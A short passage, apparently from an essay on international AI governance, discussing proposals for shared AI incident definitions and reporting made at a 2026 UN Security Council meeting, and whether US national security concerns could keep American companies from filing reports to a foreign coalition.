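American companies could provide some of what is missing on subjects where other countries can start without the United States. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, along with common standards for measuring capabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow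 agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

A coalition of other countries could invite American companies to file incident reports alongside its members. The companies might agree, since customers in those countries would like to know about failures. But the most important reports would describe hacking or dangerous biological knowledge, which the US government may regard as national security secrets. It could then stop the companies from filing them.
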